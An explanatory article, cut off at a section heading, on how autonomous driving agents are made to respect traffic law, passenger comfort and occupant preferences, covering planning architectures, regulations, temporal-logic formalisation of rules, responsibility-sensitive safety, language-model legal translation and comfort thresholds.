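# Aligning autonomous driving agents with traffic law, passenger comfort and driver preferences

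## What a driving agent is asked to satisfy

A driving agent is the software that decides how a vehicle moves, including its speed, its lane and how closely it passes a parked car. Engineers may write that software by hand, train it on recorded driving, or combine the two. To align a driving agent is to make it drive acceptably by the differing standards of everyone with a claim on its behaviour. It must avoid collisions and obey traffic law. The people aboard want a ride that does not make them ill, and they have individual preferences, such as how briskly the car pulls away from a light. No way of driving always meets all these demands, so engineers have to express each one in a form a computer can use and decide which takes priority when they conflict.

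### How a driving agent works

The traditional design is a pipeline of four stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including lanes, signs, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses what the car will do, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

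Each stage has a clear job, and engineers can usually tell which one failed, but problems arise where the stages connect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that developers may tune a perception module for object-detection scores that have little to do with good planning. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that errors also accumulate from one stage to the next.

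The planning stage usually produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point along it. The speed matters as much as the path, because two trajectories can follow the same line through a bend and still give very different rides if the car brakes early and gently on one and late and hard on the other.

An end-to-end model merges the stages into one trained system. In early versions, such as ALVINN and NVIDIA's later DAVE-2, a neural network turned images of the road directly into a steering command. This design is simple to build but hard to supervise, because the same command has different effects depending on how the vehicle is already moving, so the command alone gives little indication of whether the result will be safe. A planned trajectory is easier to inspect. Before the car acts on it, software can test it for collisions, comfort, and whether it stays on the road and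 on the route. Guan and colleagues report that trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research for this reason.

Most current end-to-end models are also less opaque than the name suggests, and many keep internal representations of lanes, objects and free space. UniAD, an influential model from 2023, handles detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but all of these tasks are designed to improve the final plan. Newer vision-language-action models can also take a person's instructions in words as input.

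These models learn mainly by imitating recorded driving, which is weak evidence of how a car ought to drive. Guan and colleagues describe a logged trajectory as one human driver's behaviour in one particular interaction, not a universal optimum. The log does not show whether the driver did something to obey the law, keep a passenger comfortable or save time. Imitation alone therefore does not separate the demands that an engineer needs to rank.

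Companies disagree about how far to merge the stages. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the firms building end-to-end systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes a different approach. It says it has a separate onboard safety system that monitors every trajectory its driving agent proposes, and calls that choice "non-negotiable" (Waymo, 2026). In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo explains that its main model also outputs compact descriptions of objects and road layout, which make such checking possible while the car is driving. Waymo competes with the firms it criticises, so its verdict on their designs deserves some caution, but a check on legality or comfort does need something explicit to check.

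Driving decisions also differ in time scale. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates operational functions, which run over milliseconds (holding the lane, braking for a sudden hazard), from tactical ones, which run over seconds (choosing a lane, accepting a gap, overtaking). Choosing the destination and scheduling the trip are strategic functions and fall outside the driving task. Most conflicts between law, comfort and preference arise at the tactical level, though a badly executed operational command can make a comfortable plan uncomfortable.

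### Driver assistance and automated driving

Who is driving depends on the kind of system in the car. With driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human remains the legal driver and must supervise. An automated driving system, or ADS, does the whole driving task while engaged, so the people aboard may be only passengers. The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and places ADS features at Levels 3 to 5. For the lower levels, the summary chart, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), reads "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. When an automated feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat is not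 driving, and at Levels 4 and 5 the feature will never require that person to take over.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, governs assistance systems that both steer and control speed. If the system starts a manoeuvre, its makers must have designed it to follow national traffic rules. If the driver starts the manoeuvre, the system only assists and does not ensure that the result is legal. The driver stays responsible in both cases. The regulation's introduction says full compliance may not be achievable because traffic rules are complicated and vary between countries, so it relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate. It also warns that the better an assistance system works, the less closely its driver is likely to watch it.

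An automated driving system (ADS) has no supervising driver to compensate for its shortcomings. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for ADS. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an ADS must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that the new framework does not cover assisted systems. The draft UN regulation on ADS is not yet in force. The UN notified countries of it on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to respond; it fails if more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object (United Nations, 2026).

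The distinction also determines whose preferences matter. In an assisted car they are mainly the driver's, and the driver can impose them directly by setting a maximum speed, pressing the accelerator or taking the wheel. In a car with an ADS they are those of the occupants, meaning anyone in the car whose comfort or wishes count, whether a supervising driver or a passenger. A driverless taxi may carry four occupants who disagree, none of whom can drive, which raises the separate question of who is responsible for a violation committed to please one of them.

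### Where the demands come from

Regulations put collision avoidance first. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, an automated driving system (ADS) must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If some risk to life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. This second rule limits how far the system can follow its occupants' preferences, since a passenger cannot buy or ask for a car that puts occupants' lives above a pedestrian's.

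Traffic law is public, binding and local. The same text obliges an ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, so driving that is legal in one country may be illegal in the next. Driving customs also vary by place. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who were developing self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, list compatibility with local driving culture among the things a car has to satisfy. Their example is the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green. Such a custom shapes what other drivers expect, but it has no legal force and sometimes conflicts with the law.

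People differ in how much motion they tolerate, but hard braking throws everyone forward, so a general standard can cover part of comfort. The European Commission's rules contain one for vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained occupants. In the absence of specific traffic rules, combined horizontal acceleration may not exceed 2.4 m/s², and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³. A bus that brakes at 2 m/s² while cornering at 2 m/s² exceeds the acceleration limit, because the two add as vectors to about 2.8 m/s², even though each alone is below it. The limit protects people from falling as much as from discomfort, and the vehicle may exceed it in an emergency.

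A preference belongs to one person and can change during a trip. In *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*, Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) imagine a car that responds to "take me to a quiet place" or picks a drop-off point to suit a passenger who is short of time. The first is mostly a request about the destination. Preferences about how the car drives (faster, smoother, further from lorries) are harder to satisfy because passengers seldom state them in terms a planner can use. Yu and colleagues note that a vehicle has to infer human intent and validate it under safety constraints, so a preference is a less certain input than a posted speed limit.

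*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey about systems built on large language models, sorts values by how widely people share them. The macro level covers universal ethics, the meso level covers the values of nations, cultures and industries, and the micro level covers those of particular organisations and tasks. Higher levels constrain lower ones. Protecting life fits the macro level, and traffic law fits the meso level quite well. The micro level would include a taxi operator's policy on waiting times, but not the passenger's preferences, because the survey expressly leaves out individual values. Comfort does not fit either, because how widely people share a value does not determine its priority in driving. Almost everyone dislikes violent motion, but comfort must still yield to a local rule about a red light.

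### Hard limits and soft costs

An engineer can give a demand to a planner in either of two forms. A hard limit is a test that a trajectory passes or fails, and the planner discards every trajectory that fails. A soft cost is a number that grows as the trajectory gets worse in some respect, and the planner trades it against other numbers. In the standard notation the planner looks for the trajectory *x* that minimises

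*w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(*x*), subject to *g*₁(*x*) ≤ 0, …, *g*ₘ(*x*) ≤ 0.

Each *c* is a soft cost, such as travel time or total jerk, and its weight *w* sets how much it counts. Each *g* is a hard limit. For a speed limit of 50 km/h, *g* would be the trajectory's top speed minus 50.

Some limits are hard because of physics. A car cannot follow a trajectory that needs more grip than its tyres can supply. Legal and moral limits are hard only because someone chose to make them so, and that choice can leave the planner with no permitted trajectory. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid hitting it only by crossing a double solid line. If "never collide" and "never cross" are both hard limits, the planner must reject both options, even though crossing the line is plainly better than hitting the obstacle. For this reason,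 their rulebook framework ranks rules by priority and has no notion of an infeasible situation, so the car picks the least bad option even when every outcome is bad.

The planner needs a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks a rule. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. The crudest measure is 0 for a trajectory that stays under the limit and 1 for any other. A better one is the time spent above the limit, and a third multiplies that time by the largest excess. Suppose two cars each spend two seconds over the limit, but one peaks at 46 km/h and the other at 70. The first two measures give both cars the same score, while the third gives 2 for the first car and 50 for the second. Censi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the most serious rule, which covers collisions with people. They propose measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that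 a car unable to avoid an impact will still brake to soften it.

Soft costs have the opposite problem. They make a violation one term in a sum, so a large enough reduction in the other terms can outweigh it. A planner with badly chosen weights will run a red light if that saves a very late passenger enough time.

UNECE's regulation on assistance systems makes a similar distinction in its wording. "Shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet, while "shall aim to" marks one that it should generally meet, though doing so may not always be appropriate or achievable. "Shall be designed to" marks a requirement that an assessor can verify better by examining the design than by testing the car. The duty to follow national traffic rules in system-initiated manoeuvres is a requirement of this third kind.

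### A van in the lane

The following example involves all of these demands and is adapted from one in which Censi and colleagues compare four trajectories past an obstacle. A car with an ADS is taking one passenger along a two-way street with a solid centre line. A delivery van has stopped ahead and blocks most of the lane. The passenger is late for an appointment and prone to motion sickness. There is just enough room to pass the van without touching the line, but only by leaving a smaller gap than the car normally would. The car has four options.

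| Option | Gap to the van | Solid line | Delay | What the passenger feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wait behind the van | Ample | Not crossed | Unknown | A stop, and later a start |
| (b) Squeeze past inside the lane | Very small | Not crossed | Short | A slow, slight swerve |
| (c) Cross the line | Normal | Crossed | Short | A moderate swerve |
| (d) Cross it by a wider margin | Generous | Crossed further | Short | A larger swerve |

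The passenger's interests conflict, since being late is a reason to hurry and being prone to carsickness is a reason not to swerve. Safety concerns also conflict. Option (b) takes the car close to a door that the van's driver may open at any moment, while (d) leaves the most room there but puts the car furthest into the path of oncoming traffic. A traffic code may or may not excuse a driver who crosses a solid line to get around an obstruction. The car also cannot tell whether the van will move in ten seconds or in twenty minutes.

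## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

The traffic code determines whether the car behind the van may cross the solid line, but legislators wrote it for people, and a planner cannot use its sentences directly. The planner needs a rule, which is a function that takes a trajectory and returns a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. Writing such a rule takes five steps: choosing the provision, working out when it applies, defining its terms, writing the formula and attaching a score. The first three are largely legal work, and if the provision is misread, the software will apply the mistake consistently.

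### From a sentence to a formula

Germany's road traffic regulations, the StVO, require a driver to stay far enough behind another vehicle "to pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) expresses this provision in logic as part of a set of motorway rules. The same paragraph of the StVO also restricts when a driver may brake, so the paper splits the paragraph into two rules.

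They then worked out that the duty to keep a distance applies only when the other vehicle is ahead in the same lane. If that vehicle has just cut in and left too short a gap, the follower has a fixed time to restore the distance, and the short gap is not a violation during that time. The team wrote all this in ordinary language first, so that lawyers could compare it with the law before anyone put it into symbols.

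Each term also needs a definition that software can evaluate. A vehicle is "in front" if its rear bumper is further along the lane than the follower's front bumper. Two vehicles are in the "same lane" if they occupy at least one lane in common, and a lane is itself a chain of short map segments. "Safe distance" needs some physics, which comes below. With the terms defined, the formula is short:

always (same lane **and** in front **and** no recent cut-in → safe distance).

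The premise, before the arrow, sets when the rule applies, and the conclusion, after it, gives the duty. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) write every rule this way in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They add exceptions to the premise as negated conditions, like "no recent cut-in" here.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The word "always" in that formula comes from temporal logic, which adds statements about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". Much of the early work on traffic rules used one version, linear temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that it cannot express how long something lasts. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals. Signal temporal logic (STL) also has intervals, and lets a formula refer directly to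 measured quantities such as speed.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) defines in words the two most useful operators of signal temporal logic. "Always" requires a condition to be true at every moment of an interval, while "eventually" requires it to be true at one moment at least. A speed limit is an "always" rule, and a duty to return to the right-hand lane within ten seconds of overtaking would be an "eventually" rule.

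STL also defines robustness, the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula, which is negative if the trajectory violates it. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), which describes the authors' software for monitoring STL formulas, calculates a formula's robustness from that of its parts. For a single comparison, robustness is the difference between the measured value and the threshold. "Not" reverses the sign. "Or" takes the larger of two values and "and" the smaller. "Always" takes the smallest value over the interval, since one bad moment is enough to break the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest.

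Suppose the limit is 13.9 m/s, or about 50 km/h, and a planned trajectory has speeds of 13.0, 13.5 and 14.4 m/s at three successive times. The margins below the limit are 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 m/s. The robustness of "speed is always at most 13.9" is the smallest margin, −0.5, so the trajectory breaks the rule by 0.5 m/s. If the engineer had mistakenly written "eventually" instead of "always", the robustness would be the largest margin, 0.9, and the trajectory would pass.

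The simplest violation score is the absolute value of the robustness when it is negative, and zero otherwise. In this example, it is 0.5. The score depends only on the worst moment, so a car that reaches 14.4 m/s once gets the same score as a car that drives at that speed for the whole trip. To account for duration, an engineer can use a score such as the product of time and excess speed, which Censi and colleagues proposed.

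Robustness can make a serious violation of a conditional rule look minor. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the rule's robustness is the larger of the margins for "not A" and "B". Suppose a rule caps speed at 30 km/h when visibility is below 50 m, and a car drives at 60 km/h with visibility of 49 m. The speed margin is −30 because the car is 30 km/h over the cap, and the visibility margin is −1 because visibility is 1 m short of the point at which the cap stops applying. The larger is −1, so a car at twice the limit appears to have broken the rule very slightly. The calculation also compares metres with kilometres per hour.

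Yamaguchi and colleagues support a variant of STL that avoids this by separating the inputs, which the system does not control, from the outputs, which it does. With visibility held fixed, the same car scores −30. The variant also identifies rules that a trajectory satisfies only because their premise never came true, which helps in checking whether a test exercised a rule.

### A safe following distance

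The best-known formula for "safe distance" comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

- do not hit someone from behind;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- right of way is given, not taken;
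- be careful where visibility is limited;
- avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The following distance belongs to the first rule. It assumes a bad case in which the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind takes some time to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes, but less hard than the lead car. The gap is safe if the cars still do not touch. For two cars going the same way, the smallest safe gap is

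*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*,

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. Take both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s².

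| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣ*ρ* | Travel at the current speed before responding | 10 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra travel from accelerating in that time | 0.25 m |
| (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)² / 2*b* | Braking to a stop from 21 m/s | 55.1 m |
| *v*_f² / 2*B* | The front car's own stopping distance, subtracted | −25 m |
| Total | Smallest safe gap | 40.4 m |

At 20 m/s, that is a gap of about two seconds. In STL, the rule is "the gap is always at least *d*", and a car following at 35 m has a robustness of about −5.4 m.

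RSS also specifies a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. During the response time, the rear car may accelerate by no more than *a*. After that, it must brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front. Each stretch of driving begins in a safe state, and if the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response restores a safe gap or stops the car before contact. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the model and also covered cars that meet head-on in one lane, where both drivers share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

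The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than *B*, and the required gap depends heavily on the chosen values. If the response time is one second, the gap grows from 40.4 m to 56.5 m. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s² too, the gap shrinks to 12.8 m. If the front car could stop dead, the gap would be 65.4 m, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this extreme assumption would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. Wet or icy roads would need different values.

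RSS is weaker legally than mathematically. It is meant as an interpretation of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Maierhofer and colleagues, in their paper on intersections, object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any national law. This objection is weaker for following distance than for the rest of the model, because the German provision on following distance describes much the same situation. Even there, the StVO gives no figure for how hard the car in front might brake.

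### Formalisation by experts

For most of the past decade, specialists translated traffic law by hand. In an early effort in 2015, Matthias Althoff and Albert Rizaldi formalized selected highway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes. They wrote the rules in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* treats this work as one of the field's precedents. Rizaldi, Althoff and Fabian Immler then used a theorem prover to prove that their safe-distance test was correct.

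In 2017 Rizaldi and a larger group moved from the Vienna Convention to German law on overtaking. According to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021), they formalised three rules and used them to monitor a vehicle. German law helped because it is more concrete than the Convention, but interpreting it required reading court decisions and legal commentaries, which partly determine what a provision means.

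The two teams that published motorway rules in 2020 had a broader scope. Maierhofer and colleagues based their rules on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers, and checked the rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. The rules use metric temporal logic and return only true or false, so a planner needs an added score to measure how badly a trajectory breaks a rule.

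Esterle and colleagues tested their rules on recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in the German recordings and about 4% in the Chinese ones. Some of these violations are due to human carelessness, and some depend on the chosen parameters, including a response time of one second. The team used the recordings partly to find mistakes in its definitions, reasoning that a rule nearly everyone breaks is probably wrong.

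Maierhofer and colleagues followed in 2022 with work on intersections, covering junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. They assumed a clear view and did not consider signals from police officers, pedestrians, cyclists, buses or railway vehicles, which gives an idea of how hard junctions are to formalise. Much of the danger lies at junctions. They cite German figures for 2019 in which mistakes about priority caused 17.6% of car accidents, and turning, reversing and pulling out caused another 18.9%. The rules on following distance and speed are the easiest to formalise, but they address a smaller share, with following too closely causing 16.1% of accidents and inappropriate speed 10.8%.

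### What resists translation

Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle, and much of it is deliberate. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic rules are imprecise because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. A car that records everything around it has plenty of evidence, but it needs a number for every vague word, and Esterle and colleagues had to find or invent several of these numbers.

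| Wording in German law | Working definition | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "Substantially higher speed" when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster | A court ruling about trucks, extended to cars |
| Traffic density that justifies leaving the right-hand lane | Eight or more vehicles within 20 m | The engineers |
| An overtaken vehicle "must not increase" its speed | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² while a vehicle is within 3 m on the left | The engineers |
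| Move back "as soon as possible" | Do not move back before the gap behind is safe | The engineers, who relaxed the duty |

The working definition in the last row changes the law's meaning. The StVO requires a driver to return to the right promptly, but the definition only forbids returning too early, so a car that stayed in the left lane for an hour would still satisfy the definition.

Exceptions in traffic law can also be formalised in different ways. German drivers may not pass on the right, except in a deceleration lane beside slow traffic, in an acceleration lane, where lanes diverge, in built-up areas away from motorways, and in dense traffic. In their 2020 formalisations of this provision, Esterle and colleagues lift the ban altogether in dense traffic, while Maierhofer and colleagues allow a car to pass a queue on the right only at a slightly higher speed. A car that passes a dense,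 crawling queue on the right 40 km/h faster than the queue is moving would satisfy the first rule and break the second.

Sometimes the law itself is inconsistent. When a lane ends, German law tells drivers to merge alternately (the "zip merge"). It also gives traffic on a motorway's main carriageway the right of way, with no exception for the zip merge. Esterle and colleagues note that a driver whose turn it is may not force the merge, and that courts often split the blame when two cars collide. They call for the law to be amended, because choosing a different formula cannot resolve the conflict.

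Rules also differ by place and change over time. In Germany, drivers may turn right on red, after stopping, only where a green-arrow sign permits it, whereas most American states allow the turn unless a sign forbids it. Speed limits differ between cities within a country, and amendments take effect on fixed dates. A usable set of formal rules therefore has to record where and from when each rule applies, and somebody has to keep it up to date. Translating the rules by hand makes this laborious, which is the main reason researchers have turned to language models.

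### Language models that read law

*TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) was an early attempt to use a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, with a person checking the results. Researchers have since tried to eliminate the human checking, or at least reduce it.

A model that reads law has to find the provisions that apply before it can interpret them. Jian, Yu and colleagues treat this as a separate task in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026). They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each describing a single situation. They also built a tree of 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection", and marked by hand which tags belong to each provision. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, then had to answer yes or no to whether a given tag belongs to a given provision. They left the model itself unchanged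 and trained, for each tag, a 20-token string of artificial input that helps the model recognise that tag in legal text.

They measured recall (the share of correct tags that the model found), precision (the share of its chosen tags that were correct) and F1, which combines the two. Without help, the model had a recall of 0.956 but a precision of only 0.193. For example, it often added the tags for intersections and crosswalks to a provision that only mentioned traffic lights. Ordinary fine-tuning raised precision to 0.873 but cut recall to 0.390. The new method reached an F1 of 0.804, compared with 0.513 for the best alternative, which looked up passages in an official document on scenario categories.

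Its precision was still only 0.763, and a wrong tag can be serious because the system retrieves a provision only if the current scene has all of the provision's tags. If a work-zone rule were wrongly tagged for rain, the car would not retrieve it on a dry day.

In the second stage, the model turns the retrieved provisions into lists of what the car must and must not do. Jian and colleagues tested this on 896 distinct combinations of tags, drawn from 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, and compared the output with requirements written by people. The score was 0.733 for mandatory behaviour, against 0.364 for the best alternative, and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, against 0.390. Jian and colleagues report these gains as relative increases of 36.9% and 38.2%, but those figures are differences in percentage points, and the scores roughly doubled.

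These scores count the words the model's text shares with the reference. "Stop before the line" and "stop after the line" share three words out of four. A good score therefore does not guarantee that a requirement is correct, or that its terms are defined well enough for a planner to use.

In a field test closer to actual driving, the researchers installed the system as an onboard monitor during a national competition in China, where 20 automated vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. More than half failed to give way properly to emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic or pedestrians with priority, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures do not show how often such vehicles break the law in ordinary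 traffic.

Jian and colleagues measured the approach's accuracy only on Chinese law, although they also used it to attach legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads in China and the United States. They acknowledge that it also needs a more flexible way to handle emergencies in which breaking a rule may be justified.

Other researchers have asked language models for executable logic instead of text. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on translating 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language made of logical statements. The rules all came from German court decisions about the solid white line. The model first identified who may or may not do what, then described the road scene implicit in the rule, and then wrote the code. It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With 19 worked examples in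 place of the staged instructions, it translated 12 correctly from ordinary language and 11 from a simplified, more regular English. The test was small, so the advantage amounts to only three or four rules, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. The model often turned a vague phrase into a named condition, such as "safe distance", without specifying the distance in metres. Prolog has no built-in notion of time, so "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a fixed prohibition. The code captured many exceptions that begin with "unless", but it did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. One of the 20 rules applies directly to the car behind the van, and allows a driver to cross a solid line "only in exceptional cases". Even a faithful translation of that rule may not let the car determine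 whether a parked van is an exceptional case.

### Rules in combination

Real scenes usually involve several rules at once. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that tests how models handle this, with about 70,000 multiple-choice questions on the traffic rules of five countries. Most of the questions come with images from a driving simulator. Level 1 questions concern a single rule. The next three levels combine compatible rules about fixed features such as signs (level 2), other road users (level 3), or both (level 4). At level 5, one rule requires an action that another forbids, and the model has to choose the action that the higher-ranking rule supports.

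The best of the 14 models, GPT-5 pro, scored 86.9% at level 1, 69.8% at level 4 and 44.2% at level 5, where guessing would give 25%. Replacing the images with a written description raised its level 5 score only to 47.4%, so errors in reading the images explain little of its poor performance there. Adding rules lowered its score further, to 34.8% when five rules conflicted. Fine-tuning one small open model on the benchmark's training questions raised its level 5 score to 60.2%. Thirty human drivers who answered a sample of questions from every level scored above 98%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what the newest ones can do.

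The level 5 questions also have weaknesses. Language models wrote them under instructions to make the correct answers "counterintuitive but reasonable". One worked example in the prompts marks option B as correct, but its explanation supports option A. The high human score suggests that few such errors remained after three models checked the questions and people reviewed 5% of them.

Deciding which answer is correct is harder when rules conflict. Ma and colleagues use a single ranking, with pedestrian safety first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers directing traffic, traffic lights, signs and road markings. They cite only China's road traffic safety law and its implementing regulations for this ranking, but their questions also cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia. A model could therefore be marked wrong for ranking two British rules as a British court would.

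## Measuring passenger comfort

No statute defines a comfortable ride, so engineers writing comfort rules have to start from how people react to motion. Strong acceleration, jerk, vibration, passing too close to other vehicles, and motion sickness can each make a ride uncomfortable. Sensors in the car can measure acceleration, jerk and vibration directly. Discomfort from passing too close also depends on what the passenger sees, and motion sickness depends on the car's motion since the trip began.

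### Acceleration, jerk and vibration

Longitudinal acceleration acts along the length of the car, pressing passengers into their seats when the car speeds up and moving them forward when it brakes. Lateral acceleration pushes them sideways in bends and lane changes. In a bend, it equals the square of the car's speed divided by the bend's radius, so a bend with a 50 m radius produces 1.4 m/s² at 30 km/h and 5.6 m/s² at 60 km/h. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Reaching a braking rate of 2 m/s² produces an average jerk of 1 m/s³ if it takes two seconds and 10 m/s³ if it takes 0.2 seconds.

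The most careful recent attempt to attach comfort ratings to these numbers comes from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They seated 23 people in a car body on a moving platform and gave each of them 136 short pulses of motion, forward, backward and to either side. The participants kept their eyes closed and rated each pulse against a reference pulse worth 100, so that a motion twice as uncomfortable scored 200. Afterwards they matched their own numbers to seven verbal ratings. These are the resulting thresholds for smooth forward pulses:

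| Rating | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | Up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | Up to 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | Up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | Up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | Up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | Above 2.12 m/s² |

The thresholds are 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways motion, which people tolerated less well, and 0.10 m/s² lower for backward motion. The "so-so" boundary of 1.23 m/s² falls within the range of 1.08 to 1.47 m/s² that Hoberock's 1976 survey of public transport gave as acceptable for steady, non-emergency acceleration.

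The upper end of the scale is less certain. The strongest pulse peaked at 2 m/s², so the boundary of "terrible" is an extrapolation. No pulse lasted longer than about 2.5 seconds, whereas a car braking from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds to stop. The participants were mostly young university staff and students. They could not see what was coming, and several said the unpredictability was itself unpleasant, so a passenger who can see a red light ahead may tolerate harder braking.

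Jerk had a less consistent effect. Twelve of the 23 participants found pulses with higher jerk *less* uncomfortable, six found them more uncomfortable, and the effect was small either way. This is probably because, at a given peak acceleration, a pulse with higher jerk is also shorter. Some participants said the brief pulses were over too quickly to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues therefore do not rule out that high jerk makes a ride worse.

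Published jerk limits differ more than tenfold. Förstberg's 2000 study of Swedish trains found that a fifth of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral jerk of 0.42 m/s³. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a limit of 0.9 m/s³, Hoberock's survey suggested 2.94, and the European Commission's rule for vehicles with standing occupants allows 5. Part of the spread comes from signal processing. Engineers usually calculate jerk from measured acceleration, which amplifies noise, so they smooth the signal first. When Förstberg changed the filter, the threshold moved from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³, so a jerk limit means little unless the filter is also specified.

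How well existing vehicles seem to perform also depends on the chosen limit. In *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, Elayan and Kontar (2026) set thresholds of 2.5 m/s³ for a jerky ride and 2.0 m/s² for uncomfortable braking. They applied both to recordings of vehicles with driver assistance or conditional automation in Washington, D.C. About 75% of the vehicles exceeded the jerk threshold at some point, although most of their driving was well below it.

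The usual reference for vibration is ISO 2631, an international standard on whole-body vibration. It weights the measured acceleration by frequency, because people are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others, and then takes the root mean square, a kind of average that gives large values more influence. This works well for sustained shaking, such as on a rough road, but poorly for manoeuvres. In the simulator experiment, the ISO vibration model explained only 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while a model built on peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape explained 75%. The ISO model also predicted that discomfort would rise with frequency over the range tested, but discomfort fell.

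### Closeness to other vehicles

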